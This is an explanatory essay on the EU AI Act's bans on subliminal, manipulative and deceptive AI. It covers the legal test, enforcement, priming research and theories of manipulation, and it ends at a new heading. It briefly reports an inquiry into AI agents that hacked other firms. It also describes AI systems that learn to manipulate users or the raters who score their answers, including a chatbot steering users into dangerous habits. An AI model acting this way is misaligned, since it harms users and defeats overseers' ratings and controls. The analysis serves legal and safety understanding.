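# Subliminal techniques and manipulation: the psychology behind the ban in Article 5 of the EU AI Act

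## What Article 5 forbids and how its test works

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. Systems with minimal risk face no new duties, riskier ones must meet safety or labelling requirements, and Article 5 lists the practices that are banned outright. Since 2 December 2026, these have included using AI to make sexual or intimate images of people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Points (a) and (b) of Article 5 deal with psychological influence and have applied since 2 February 2025. Point (a) bans AI systems that seriously harm people through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. Point (b) bans systems that do so by exploiting a vulnerability due to a person's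 age, disability or social or economic situation.

The Act defines none of these psychological terms, so lawyers turn to two aids, neither of which is binding. The first is the recitals, the numbered statements of reasons at the start of an EU law, which help to interpret its articles. *Recital 29*, in the European Commission's online AI Act Explorer, covers points (a) and (b). The second is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), published on 4 February 2025. The Commission postponed formal adoption until the Guidelines had been translated into all official EU languages, as heise online reported in *AI Act in practice*. The Italian legal site BioDiritto, in *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), dates the adoption to July 2025, and the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, in *Prohibited practices*,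 gives 29 July 2025 as the day the translations became available. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission acknowledges in paragraph 5 of the Guidelines.

### From the 2021 proposal to the final text

The Commission's original proposal, of April 2021, was much narrower than the final text, and its wording differed on almost every element. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) reproduces that wording.

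| Element | 2021 proposal | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques under (a) | Subliminal only | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| Vulnerabilities under (b) | Age, physical or mental disability | Age, disability, specific social or economic situation |
| Link to behaviour | Used "in order to" distort it | With the objective or the effect of distorting it |
| Harm | Physical or psychological | Significant harm, which can also be financial |

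In its briefings on the proposal, the Commission illustrated point (a) with an inaudible sound played in truck cabs to keep drivers at the wheel for longer than is healthy or safe. AI finds the frequency that does this best. For point (b), it described a talking doll that lures a child into increasingly dangerous games. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought both examples bordered on the fantastical, but they also raised more serious legal objections. A ban that depends on intent is easy to dodge, because few vendors will admit that they meant to distort anyone's behaviour. Harm to an individual can also build up slowly, without any single event grave enough to prove, and the draft did not cover harm to groups. They concluded that the bans might have little practical impact.

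The final text addresses part of this. It no longer requires intent, since a distorting effect is enough. The Council of the EU, where the national governments sit, had already included effects as well as aims in its text of November 2022, although some accounts credit the European Parliament with that change. Point (a) now also covers harm to groups, and recital 29 mentions harm that accumulates over time. But the harm must now be "significant", a word missing from the 2021 wording.

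### Four conditions and a causal link

Each ban has four conditions, which the European Commission sets out in paragraphs 60 and 61 of the Guidelines for point (a) and in paragraphs 98 and 99 for point (b). All four must hold at once:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique or, under point (b), exploits one of the listed vulnerabilities.
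3. The technique or exploitation has the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm. The ban does not cover a manipulative sales bot that costs its users a few euros, because the harm is too small. It also does not apply when someone is seriously injured but no such technique caused the injury.

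The market condition is rarely hard to meet. It covers both the provider, who develops and markets a system, and the deployer, who uses it. "Placing on the market" means making a system available in the EU for the first time, and "putting into service" means supplying it for first use, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Someone who uses AI for purely personal purposes does not count as a deployer, but a fraudster cannot rely on this exemption because the Commission does not treat criminal activity as personal. Article 5 also applies to systems released under free and open-source licences.

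Responsibility is harder to assign for general-purpose chatbots, since the same product can draft a letter or talk someone into a ruinous investment. In paragraph 40, the European Commission divides it between providers, who should build in feasible and proportionate safeguards against manipulation they can reasonably foresee, and deployers, who should not bypass those safeguards.

The objective in the "objective or effect" condition need not appear in any document. Paragraph 82 distinguishes it from the system's "intended purpose", the use a provider declares in its manuals and advertising, because hardly any provider advertises manipulation. The objective may be the provider's or the deployer's, or it may be implicit in how the system works.

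### Material distortion and the average person

Under point (a), a technique materially distorts behaviour when it "appreciably" impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The European Commission reads "appreciably" as a substantial reduction in that ability, well beyond a minor influence. For a decision to be informed, the Commission says, the person should understand the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might be affecting their behaviour. Point (b) has no impairment clause, so an authority has one less thing to show. The Commission explains in paragraph 113 that this is because children and other vulnerable people already have less capacity to make such decisions.

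The phrase "materially distort" comes from consumer law. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids traders from using practices that materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour, or are likely to. In paragraph 80, the Commission treats the directive as a model and draws on the Court's case law about it. In *Canal Digital Danmark* (2016), the Court held that a practice need only be likely to affect a purchase, so a regulator does not have to prove that it did. Even accurate information can mislead if the trader presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision.

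In law, the average consumer is a hypothetical person who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Regulators judge how such a person would typically react and do not have to show that some percentage of customers were misled. In *Compass Banca* (2024) the Court accepted that cognitive biases may impair even this person's decisions.

For the AI Act, the equivalent is the average member of the group that a system targets. This standard works tolerably well for an advertisement that everyone sees, but badly when a system writes a different message for each user, because a message tuned to one person's fears may have little effect on the average reader. Paragraph 81 therefore lets authorities take the perspective of a specific individual when the average is difficult or ineffective to assess, and the Commission names personalised manipulation as such a case. Chatbots routinely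 adapt to their users, so this exception could easily become the usual approach.

Under the AI Act too, it is enough that a technique can materially distort behaviour, but paragraph 84 requires sufficient indication that this effect is likely. An authority must consider all the circumstances, existing scientific knowledge and any available information about the system's impact in real life. If psychological experiments find that a technique hardly ever changes what people do, the authority will struggle to show that it can materially distort behaviour.

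Article 5 also covers decisions of any kind, including what to eat or whether to hurt someone, while the directive it is modelled on protects only decisions about buying and selling. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius saw this extension in the 2021 draft but thought the harm requirement removed much of its value.

### Significant harm and what a provider could foresee

The harm may be physical (which includes damage to property), psychological, financial or economic. The Act does not define "significant", so the European Commission borrows from other EU law. The two judgments it cites, *Waddenvereniging* (2004) and *Sweetman* (2013), are about protected natural habitats, but the criteria it derives in paragraph 92 are general enough to apply to harm from AI. Authorities should consider how severe the harm is, in what context it arises and whether it adds to other harm. They should also consider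 how many people it affects and how intensely, whether those people are especially vulnerable, and whether it lasts or can be undone.

Death, serious injury and the destruction of property count as significant harm. Bruises and temporary discomfort don't, but an authority must still check whether children are among the victims, how many people the system affects and whether there is other harm as well. Psychological harm is harder to judge because it may build up unnoticed and is difficult to measure. The Commission gives the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, which could lead to harms such as suicidal behaviour. The Commission sets no clinical threshold for psychological harm and no minimum sum for financial harm, so two authorities could reasonably disagree about the same facts.

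Since harm need only be "reasonably likely", an authority can act before anyone suffers it. The Commission considers it particularly relevant whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took appropriate steps to prevent it (paragraph 94). The standard is objective and draws on technical and scientific criteria, so a company's sincere belief that its product was safe is not decisive. The steps the Commission recommends include clear information about a system's limits, user controls, compliance with other relevant laws and adherence to industry standards. Harm from outside causes does not count if the company could neither foresee nor control them, as when a user becomes depressed over events in their private life.

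This part of the Guidelines goes somewhat beyond the text of the Act. Points (a) and (b) contain no clause about precautions. Recital 29 mentions foreseeability only to explain when an intention to distort behaviour cannot be assumed, and it adds that the ban can apply even if nobody intended the harm. The Commission has in effect given careful companies something close to a defence, though the Court of Justice may reject it.

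### The test applied to a well-being chatbot

Paragraph 84 gives an example that covers every part of the test. A company offers an AI chatbot meant to support a healthy lifestyle with tailored advice on psychological and physical exercises. But the chatbot exploits users' individual vulnerabilities and steers some of them into dangerous habits, such as excessive sport without rest or water.

The company has placed the system on the market, so the opening condition holds. The technique is manipulative because the chatbot influences users through their personal weaknesses. It does not matter that nobody designed it to do this, because the European Commission accepts in paragraph 69 that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training. There is material distortion if certain users can reasonably be expected to follow the advice and do what they would not otherwise have done. Because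 the advice is tailored, an authority could judge this by its effect on those users rather than on the average customer. A heart attack is significant harm. If the company took no appropriate measures to prevent such outcomes, the ban applies, even though the company meant well and even if no user has collapsed yet.

Small changes to the facts alter the result. If the worst outcome is a week of sore muscles, the harm is probably too slight. If the company tested the chatbot, built in suitable safeguards and the manipulative behaviour was incidental, the Commission would not regard the technique as purposefully manipulative. If the chatbot just gets a fact about hydration wrong, that may not be a deceptive technique, although the Commission is less forgiving of such errors in sensitive fields such as health.

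### Enforcement, fines and cases so far

Member states were at first responsible for enforcement. Each had to designate a market surveillance authority, the type of regulator that also polices product safety, while the European Data Protection Supervisor covered the EU's own institutions. According to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, these authorities can inspect a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, request corrective measures and impose penalties. Member states have been slow to set them up. The deadline was 2 August 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries.

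An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, then moved part of the work to the Commission's AI Office. Since 27 July 2026, the office has had exclusive competence over two groups of systems, as PPC Land explains in *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, with some exceptions such as critical infrastructure. The second is AI inside very large online platforms and search engines, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. The AI Office would therefore handle a case about the well-being chatbot if the model's developer also offered the chatbot, but a national authority would handle it if a start-up built the chatbot on another company's model and sold it as a separate app.

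Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain. According to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, the AI Office takes complaints through an online form, requires complainants to give their names, and treats complaints confidentially.

Penalties for breaching Article 5 have been available since 2 August 2025, as Paul, Weiss noted in *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices*. They are the highest in the Act, with a maximum for companies of EUR 35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. The 7% figure is higher once turnover passes EUR 500 million. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists adjusted caps for smaller firms among the amending law's changes.

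The European Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because of the size of these fines and because breaches of Article 5 interfere most with the freedoms of others (paragraph 57). But in the same document it also asks for a comprehensive approach to protection that includes indirect and systemic harm (paragraph 93), and it recommends precaution where children and other vulnerable people are at risk (paragraph 115). An authority with a borderline case could therefore find support for either outcome.

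As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known investigation, complaint or decision under point (a) or (b). Confidential complaints may exist, and the AI Office and the national authorities began general enforcement of the Act only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office's best-known inquiry so far, into OpenAI and Anthropic, is about AI agents that hacked other firms (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026), not manipulation.

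## Subliminal techniques: two meanings and the evidence

"Subliminal" means below the threshold, and researchers work with two thresholds. A stimulus passes the objective threshold when it is strong enough to affect what a person does, and the subjective threshold when the person notices it. Subliminal stimuli lie between the two, so they affect behaviour without the person noticing them. A word on a screen might have no effect when shown for one hundredth of a second, speed up a reader's next response at four hundredths, and be easy to read at twenty hundredths.

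*What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) describes these thresholds and explains why they have no fixed value. Some people have sharper senses than others, and the same person notices less when tired or distracted. Whether a flash is subliminal therefore depends on the person and the moment.

### The narrow definition and the broad one

Under the narrow definition, a technique is subliminal if the person is unaware of the stimulus. Under the broad definition, which Bermúdez and colleagues favour, a technique is subliminal if the person is likely to remain unaware of the influence attempt, how it works, or its effects on their decisions, values or beliefs, even if they can see or hear the stimulus. Bermúdez and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which researchers changed voting preferences by more than 20% by reordering the same 30 search results, while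 many participants did not notice the intervention. Only the broad definition covers this experiment, because all the participants could see the results.

Bermúdez and colleagues object to the narrow definition partly because researchers still disagree about how much unnoticed stimuli affect behaviour. They also think it misses most of the AI-driven influence that people worry about. Their legal argument relies on the Council's draft of November 2022, where a recital mentioned stimuli that people cannot perceive "or other subliminal techniques". That wording implies some subliminal techniques use stimuli people can perceive.

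The legal argument is weaker now. In the final Act, recital 29 refers to "other manipulative or deceptive techniques" instead, and Article 5 bans those in their own right. The draft mentioned only subliminal techniques, so the broad definition was a way to cover manipulation, which is no longer necessary. Bermúdez and colleagues, whose work Huawei funded, also meant their definition as a guide for design teams, not as a test of legal compliance.

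The European Commission nevertheless adopted something very close to it. Under paragraph 65 of the Guidelines, a subliminal technique must be capable of influencing behaviour while the person is unaware of the influence, how it works, or its effects on their decisions, values or opinions. The paper lists the same three kinds of unawareness in the same order, although paragraph 65 does not cite it.

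Few people know how a video platform picks their next clip, so a literal reading of paragraph 65 would make almost every recommender system a subliminal technique. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own advice to interpret the bans narrowly. Bermúdez and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that a technique must produce the unawareness predictably, and that the ban also requires material distortion and harm. The predictability requirement does little to exclude recommender systems, because users are predictably unaware of how they work. The limits would therefore have to come mostly from the requirements of distortion and harm.

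The seven examples in paragraph 65 do not all fit the narrow definition:

| Example in the Guidelines | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Images or text flashed during a video | Yes | Yes |
| Quiet or masked sounds and speech | Yes | Yes |
| Faint touch | Yes | Yes |
| Cues "entirely undetectable" by the senses | Only if they can have an effect | Only if they can have an effect |
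| Images hidden inside other images | Yes | Yes |
| Misdirection of attention | No | Yes |
| Altered sense of time | No | Yes |

Misdirection works through something the person notices. A bright button draws the user's eye, so they overlook the fee printed beside it, but the button is what influences them. An app can also use visible countdowns and delays to alter people's sense of time, making them impatient or dependent. In both cases, users see the button or the countdown but don't notice that it is influencing them.

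If a cue is "entirely undetectable", meaning that the senses cannot register it at all, it falls below the objective threshold and by definition has no effect. But the Commission's illustration is an image flashed too quickly for the eye to detect "consciously", which suggests that the Commission meant cues people cannot notice but still process. In that case, the example adds little to the ones about flashed images and quiet sounds.

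### What a ban on unnoticed stimuli assumes

Influence that people fail to understand is common and often effective. The scientific dispute is about stimuli that people fail to notice, and a ban on those makes sense only if three things are true:

1. Unnoticed stimuli change behaviour.
2. The change is large and lasting enough to alter a decision that matters.
3. An AI system can produce it outside the laboratory.

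### Whether unnoticed stimuli change behaviour

Most of the evidence comes from masked priming. Priming is a change in someone's response to one thing caused by earlier exposure to another, and a mask is an image that hides the earlier thing. In a classic experiment of 1998, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues asked people to judge whether numbers were smaller or larger than five. A trial went like this:

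1. A string of random letters appeared on the screen.
2. A number word, the prime, replaced it very briefly.
3. Another string of random letters covered the prime, so that participants could not see it.
4. A clearly visible number, the target, appeared.
5. The participant pressed a key for "smaller" or "larger" as fast as possible, and the computer recorded the time.

People answered faster when the prime and the target were on the same side of five (such as one and three) than when they were on opposite sides (such as one and eight), so the hidden number apparently affected their responses.

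To check that participants really missed the primes, researchers usually run a second test. They show the same sequences again and ask people to classify the prime instead of the target, guessing if necessary. The score is d′ = z(H) − z(F). H is the share of small primes that a person correctly calls small, F is the share of large primes that they wrongly call small, and z converts each share into units of the normal distribution. A d′ of zero means pure guessing. (Some psychologists use "objective threshold" for the point at which people do no better than guess on such a test, which is not how Bermúdez and colleagues use the term.)

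*Mechanisms of Masked Priming* (Van den Bussche, Van den Noortgate and Reynvoet, 2009) combined 54 studies of this kind. It measured the effect as the average difference in response time divided by the standard deviation of that difference across participants. The effect was 0.80 when people sorted targets into categories, and 0.47 when they read words aloud or told words from non-words. In the sorting tasks, the estimated effect was still 0.44 when d′ was zero.

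These figures measure how consistent the effect is across people, not how much it matters. A delay too short for anyone to notice can produce a large value if nearly everyone shows it. Part of the effect may also come from habit. In the sorting tasks, the effect was 1.08 when the primes also appeared as targets, so that participants had practised responding to them, and 0.57 when the primes were new.

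There is also serious doubt about whether participants were unaware. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Sorrel and colleagues (2025), in *The Conscious Side of 'Subliminal' Linguistic Priming*, pooled the visibility tests from 16 experiments on grammatical priming, in which a noun, for example, speeds up the response to another noun. The average d′ was 0.11. Someone with that score and no bias towards either answer would be right about 52% of the time, slightly better than chance. Most of the individual experiments missed this because they were too small. Detecting it reliably takes at least 49 participants, and the largest experiment had 39.

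Researchers have another argument that people are unaware of the primes. If glimpsing the primes caused the effect, people who see them better should show more priming, but studies often find no such correlation. This argument only works if priming and visibility are both measured reliably. To check, Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues split the trials of one well-known data set in half and compared each person's scores on the two halves. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, reliability was at most 0.53 for priming and 0.49 for visibility. Measurements this noisy can easily hide a real correlation. The priming effect was between 3 and 16 milliseconds.

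A common remedy is to discard the participants who did well on the visibility test and analyse the rest. This doesn't solve the problem, because some of those who remain can see the primes and scored badly by chance. In *How (not) to demonstrate unconscious priming*, Stein and colleagues (2024) used their own data to show that this kind of selection, together with small samples and standard significance tests, can make priming look unconscious when the evidence doesn't support that conclusion. They also say that many past experiments, including their own, fall short of good practice. *Functional dissociations versus post-hoc selection* (2024), by the psychologist Thomas Schmidt and a co-author, argues that discarding individual trials is no safer, because people may still be quite sensitive to the stimulus on the trials that remain.

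The evidence for more complex unconscious thought is weaker. A 2012 study reported that people could follow an unseen instruction to add two unseen digits. *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules* (Tal and Mudrik, 2024) repeated it in two large experiments and found no such effect. *Individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing* (Yaron, Faivre and colleagues, 2025) tested whether averages hide real effects because unseen stimuli push some people one way and others the opposite way. It found no reliable sign of this in 26 earlier null results from 470 participants.

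Wen, Rohr and Kiefer are less sceptical. In *Does Affective Processing Require Awareness?* (2025), they describe masked priming as reliable in a variety of domains. The safest conclusion is that a barely visible word or digit can speed up or slow down a response someone is already about to make. It is still unclear whether this ever happens with no awareness at all.

### How large and lasting the changes are

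Even researchers who are confident the effect exists find it very brief. Greenwald, Draine and Abrams (1996) reported that subliminal words reliably influenced how people judged the next word, but only if it followed within about 100 milliseconds. The hidden words had no detectable effect on the next trial. A decision to buy something or to stop taking a medicine takes far longer than 100 milliseconds.

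The popular belief in stronger effects goes back to James Vicary, an American market researcher. In 1957 he announced that he had flashed "Eat Popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on a cinema screen for a fraction of a millisecond at a time, and that popcorn sales had risen by more than half and cola sales by about 18%. Nobody could reproduce these increases. In 1962 Vicary admitted that he had collected too little data to draw any conclusion, and historians of advertising generally think he made the result up.

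In the best-known modern attempt, published in 2006, the Dutch psychologist Johan Karremans and two colleagues flashed the brand name Lipton Ice for 23 milliseconds at a time while participants did an unrelated visual task, then asked which of two drinks they would prefer. The hidden name made people more likely to pick Lipton Ice, but only if they were thirsty. Follow-up studies in 2011 and 2013 found that it did not sway people who already drank the brand habitually, and that a warning about subliminal advertising weakened its effect. Karremans took part in both, so neither is an independent replication. Even if the finding is sound, it concerns an immediate choice between two soft drinks by people who wanted a drink anyway.

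Psychologists have made much bolder claims about social priming, in which exposure to an idea is supposed to change how people act. In the most famous example, from 1996, John Bargh and colleagues reported that students walked more slowly after unscrambling sentences that contained words about old age. The students could see the words and were unaware only of their influence, so the experiment fits the broad definition but not the narrow one. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) similarly distinguishes the older research on immediate reactions to unnoticed stimuli from Bargh's much stronger claim of a lasting influence on behaviour. Another experiment in the 1996 article did use subliminal primes. Participants who had unknowingly seen faces of Black men reacted more aggressively when asked to restart a task.

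Researchers dispute whether social priming exists. In *Priming Behavior*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023) combined 862 effects from 351 studies and found that primes shifted behaviour by 0.37 standard deviations on average. The effect remained after several corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish studies that find an effect and leave out those that don't. But people could see the primes in 726 of the 862 cases, so the average mostly reflects visible primes.

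Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, looked instead at 70 attempts to repeat earlier experiments as closely as possible. Of the 18 attempts whose team included one of the original authors, 12 succeeded, and the average effect across the 18 was 0.40. None of the 52 attempts by independent teams succeeded, and their average effect was 0.002.

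The independent replications deserve more weight because, as Mac Giolla and colleagues point out, no statistical correction can fully make up for the many failed studies missing from the literature. Some defenders of priming reply that it depends on subtle features of the setting. For that to explain the results, all 52 independent attempts would have had to get those features wrong, and an effect that fragile would be of little use to a manipulator.

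Neither average covers subliminal primes alone. A visible word is a much stronger stimulus than one people can hardly see, so if visible words fail to change behaviour in independent tests, there is little reason to expect more from subliminal ones. One could still argue that unseen primes should work better because people can resist only what they notice, and the experiment with the warning gives this some support.

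### Whether an AI system could do it outside the laboratory

Laboratory researchers control almost everything that determines whether a stimulus goes unnoticed. Tal and Mudrik seated each participant in a dim room, 60 centimetres from the screen, and adjusted the stimuli to that person's own threshold. Even so, 74 of the 269 people in their first experiment did better than chance on a visibility test. An app may be used in sunlight, on different screens and by people who look away. It could in principle use AI to adjust its stimuli to each user, but no published experiment appears to show this working.

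There is little evidence from everyday settings. Bermúdez and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which faint vibrations in a car's seat and seatbelt signalled energy consumption to the driver. People drove more economically on the routes with vibrations, including those who said they had not felt any. This is closer to real life than a flashed digit, and driving is continuous, so small corrections add up. But the study relied on drivers' own reports to show that they were unaware of the vibrations, and people differ in how sure they must be before they report feeling something.

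AI has made another technique possible, which is to change images too slightly for people to notice. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues at Google altered photographs to fool image-recognition systems. They showed people two versions of the same picture, one altered so that a system would label it a cat and the other so that it would label it something else, and asked which looked more like a cat. People picked the "cat" version more often than chance, although neither picture looked like a cat. They did so even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, and they could look for as long as they liked. Also in 2023, Guy Gaziv and colleagues at MIT used specially trained networks to find small changes that strongly altered which object people saw in a picture.

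These experiments matter because a machine found stimuli that a human designer could not have found by hand. But they measured what people see, and nobody has shown that such changes can lead someone to a harmful decision or that the effect lasts once the picture is gone.

### An old panic or a sensible precaution

On this evidence, a critic can fairly say that the ban on subliminal techniques revives the panic that Vicary started. Within about a year of his announcement, trade associations in the United States and Britain had barred subliminal advertising. The EU banned it on television in 1989, and that ban is now part of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive of 2010. The European Commission cites the directive in the Guidelines as a precedent, but the earlier ban reflects lawmakers' worry about the technique and is not evidence that it works.

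The precautionary reply is that a ban places little burden on honest businesses, which hardly need hidden messages, and that the technology may improve before there is better evidence. In paragraph 66 the Commission warns that combining AI with virtual reality, brain-computer interfaces and other neurotechnology raises the risk of effective subliminal manipulation, and it mentions "dream-hacking" and "brain spyware". Its one worked example is a game that uses a headset to read brain activity and secretly trains the player's brain to give away information such as bank details. This is alarming, but the game extracts secrets, and it is not obvious what decision the player has made.

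Precaution is a better argument for the audiovisual ban than for Article 5. The 2010 directive forbids subliminal techniques in audiovisual advertising whether or not they work or hurt anyone. Article 5 applies only if its conditions on behaviour and harm are also met. A company that hides ineffective messages in an AI-made video advert would therefore break the directive but probably not Article 5. If unnoticed stimuli are as weak as the experiments suggest, the AI Act's ban on subliminal techniques in the narrow sense will rarely apply.

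### A language course and a stop-smoking chatbot

The Guidelines discuss two products that use subliminal techniques for the user's benefit. One, in paragraph 130, is an AI system that uses them to help people learn a foreign language faster. The Commission does not consider this manipulative if the system is transparent and users freely consent.

The two definitions classify this course differently. Under the broad definition it is arguably no longer subliminal, because a learner who knows that the course contains hidden words, how they are supposed to work and what they should achieve is not unaware in any of the ways the definition requires. Under the narrow definition it is still subliminal, because the learner cannot see the words even after agreeing to them. If hidden words leave no memory trace, as Greenwald and colleagues found, they are also a poor way to teach vocabulary, and properly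 informed consent would mean telling customers so.

The chatbot in paragraph 134 uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards healthier habits, such as giving up smoking. The European Commission places it outside the ban because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. The Commission doesn't say that the users agreed to the hidden influence. Yet in paragraph 132, on medical treatment, it requires explicit consent for using subliminal techniques on patients. A chatbot that treats nicotine addiction could plausibly fall under either paragraph.

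The chatbot is lawful under Article 5 because it is harmless, even if it influences users without their knowledge. But the Commission also justifies the ban as a way to protect autonomy, and a smoker who quits because of messages they never noticed has not decided freely, although quitting is good for their health.

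## Manipulation and deception: how they differ from persuasion

Most AI influence works without hidden stimuli. A chatbot, for example, addresses its users openly in sentences they can read, so a ban on such stimuli rarely affects it. But Article 5 also bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", and applying that ban requires distinguishing a chatbot that uses unfair means from one that is merely convincing.

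In paragraph 67 of the Guidelines, the European Commission describes a purposefully manipulative technique as one that is designed, or objectively aims, to influence behaviour in a way that undermines autonomy and free choice. This description doesn't specify what undermines autonomy. Advertising, flattery and a friend's disappointment can all change people's minds without giving them better reasons, but few people would want to ban all three.

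### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, sorts most of their theories into three groups.

On one account, manipulation bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as people once feared, because viewers would buy a product without thinking about whether to. But the account doesn't fit many guilt trips, since people often think at length before giving in to one. Widening it to cover any non-rational influence would make it too broad. It would then include graphic smoking warnings and wearing a good suit to a job interview, which work partly on feelings or impressions but which hardly anyone would call manipulation.

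Another account treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator gets the target into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an unwarranted suspicion or excessive guilt, as Iago does to Othello. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account. Nagging poses a difficulty for it, because a teenager who keeps asking for a new phone need not tell the parents anything false, and the parents may give in with an accurate view of the situation.

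Some supporters of the trickery account say the manipulator must regard the belief or emotion as faulty, while others say it must actually be faulty. An AI system that has no opinions could manipulate people only if the second view is right.

On the remaining account, manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. In an example from 1986, a doctor makes clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced but takes it because refusing would be awkward. Iago is the counterexample, since misdirection needs no pressure. Most supporters of this account accept that and claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate.

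Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure does not explain why the two belong together. The philosopher Robert Noggle argues that both lead people into mistakes. A tricked person believes or feels something they shouldn't, and a pressured person acts against their better judgement. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen thinks no strict definition is possible and that cases resemble each other to a greater or lesser degree. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that an approximate definition is good enough for a law, provided it identifies the right targets.

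The European Commission has in effect followed Sunstein's approach. It says that manipulative techniques "typically" exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or situations that make people easier to influence, which describes common cases without giving a test. The lack of a test is reasonable in philosophy, but it is more of a problem for a company that faces the highest fines in the Act.

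### Hidden influence and open pressure

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. The target isn't aware of the influence and "couldn't easily become aware of" it. This account fits misdirection and the use of cognitive biases well. It also explains why manipulation threatens autonomy, because people cannot critically examine an influence they don't know about.

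The view that manipulation must be hidden fits guilt trips and peer pressure badly, because the target usually notices them. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but when teenagers press a friend to smoke, the friend knows what they want.

Michael Klenk concludes that manipulation can be open. He sees manipulators as careless because they choose a method because it works, without regard for whether it reveals any reasons for the target to do what they want. On this view, a salesperson who cries to close a deal is manipulative even if the customer sees through the tears, because the tears have nothing to do with whether the product is good.

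Under the AI Act, as in Klenk's account, manipulation need not be hidden. Recital 29 also covers people who are aware of an attempt to influence them but cannot control or resist it, and in paragraph 128 the European Commission calls manipulation covert only "in most cases". But the recital requires more than carelessness, so an app that nags its users openly and is easy to ignore may be manipulative in Klenk's sense and still fall outside the ban.

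Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, reached a similar view while lawmakers were still negotiating the text. They consider covertness a good sign of manipulation but warn that it misses cases such as guilt trips. AI researchers often still treat manipulation as covert. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for instance, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users towards an objective hidden from them. Studies that use this definition will tend to miss open pressure, which the Act can cover.

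### Intent, and systems that learn to manipulate

The word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must mean to manipulate, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius listed intent among four necessary conditions for manipulation. Some philosophers think manipulation requires less than that. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to want a result and be reckless about how to get it. Kate Manne describes a woman who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, which makes them feel guilty. Manne thinks this can be manipulation even though the woman never consciously intended it.

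Software makes the problem harder because an algorithm can select a design that no person chose. For example, an algorithm might test many versions of an app's notifications and keep whichever brings users back most often. That version may be one that people would call manipulative if a designer had chosen it.

As with the well-being chatbot, the ban covers such systems unless the manipulation is "merely incidental" and the provider took suitable precautions. According to the European Commission, a system may learn to manipulate because its training data contains many examples of manipulation, or because manipulating the people who rate its answers earns it better ratings.

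For the example about training data, the Commission cites *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023), which analyses manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if changing them helps it achieve its objective. A recommender system, for example, may get more engagement by making its users more predictable. A system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.

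This definition does not support the Commission's line. A chatbot might make users feel guilty only because it imitates the many guilt trips in its training data. It isn't planning anything, so it has no intent by Carroll and colleagues' standard. Yet the Commission includes learning from such data among its examples of manipulation that the ban covers.

The condition about precautions causes a different problem, because precautions affect how much a company is to blame but not the purpose of its technique. If two companies' chatbots manipulate users in exactly the same way, but only one company tested for this and added safeguards, the Commission could excuse that company and not the other.

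The line makes more sense as a rule about negligence. In *Manipulation and the AI Act*, Krook (2025) suggests that intention could mean that harm was foreseeable, as in negligence, or that a system could take its intention from its designer. Krook acknowledges that this becomes more complicated when a deep learning system acts independently of its builders.

Incentives would give an authority something firmer to examine. Carroll and colleagues discuss causal influence diagrams, which map what a system can affect and what its reward depends on. If the reward depends on what users do, and the system can easily change their behaviour, it will often have an incentive to do so. If guilt trips raised a chatbot's reward during training, it makes little sense to call them incidental, whatever the provider intended.

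### Deliberate deception and honest errors

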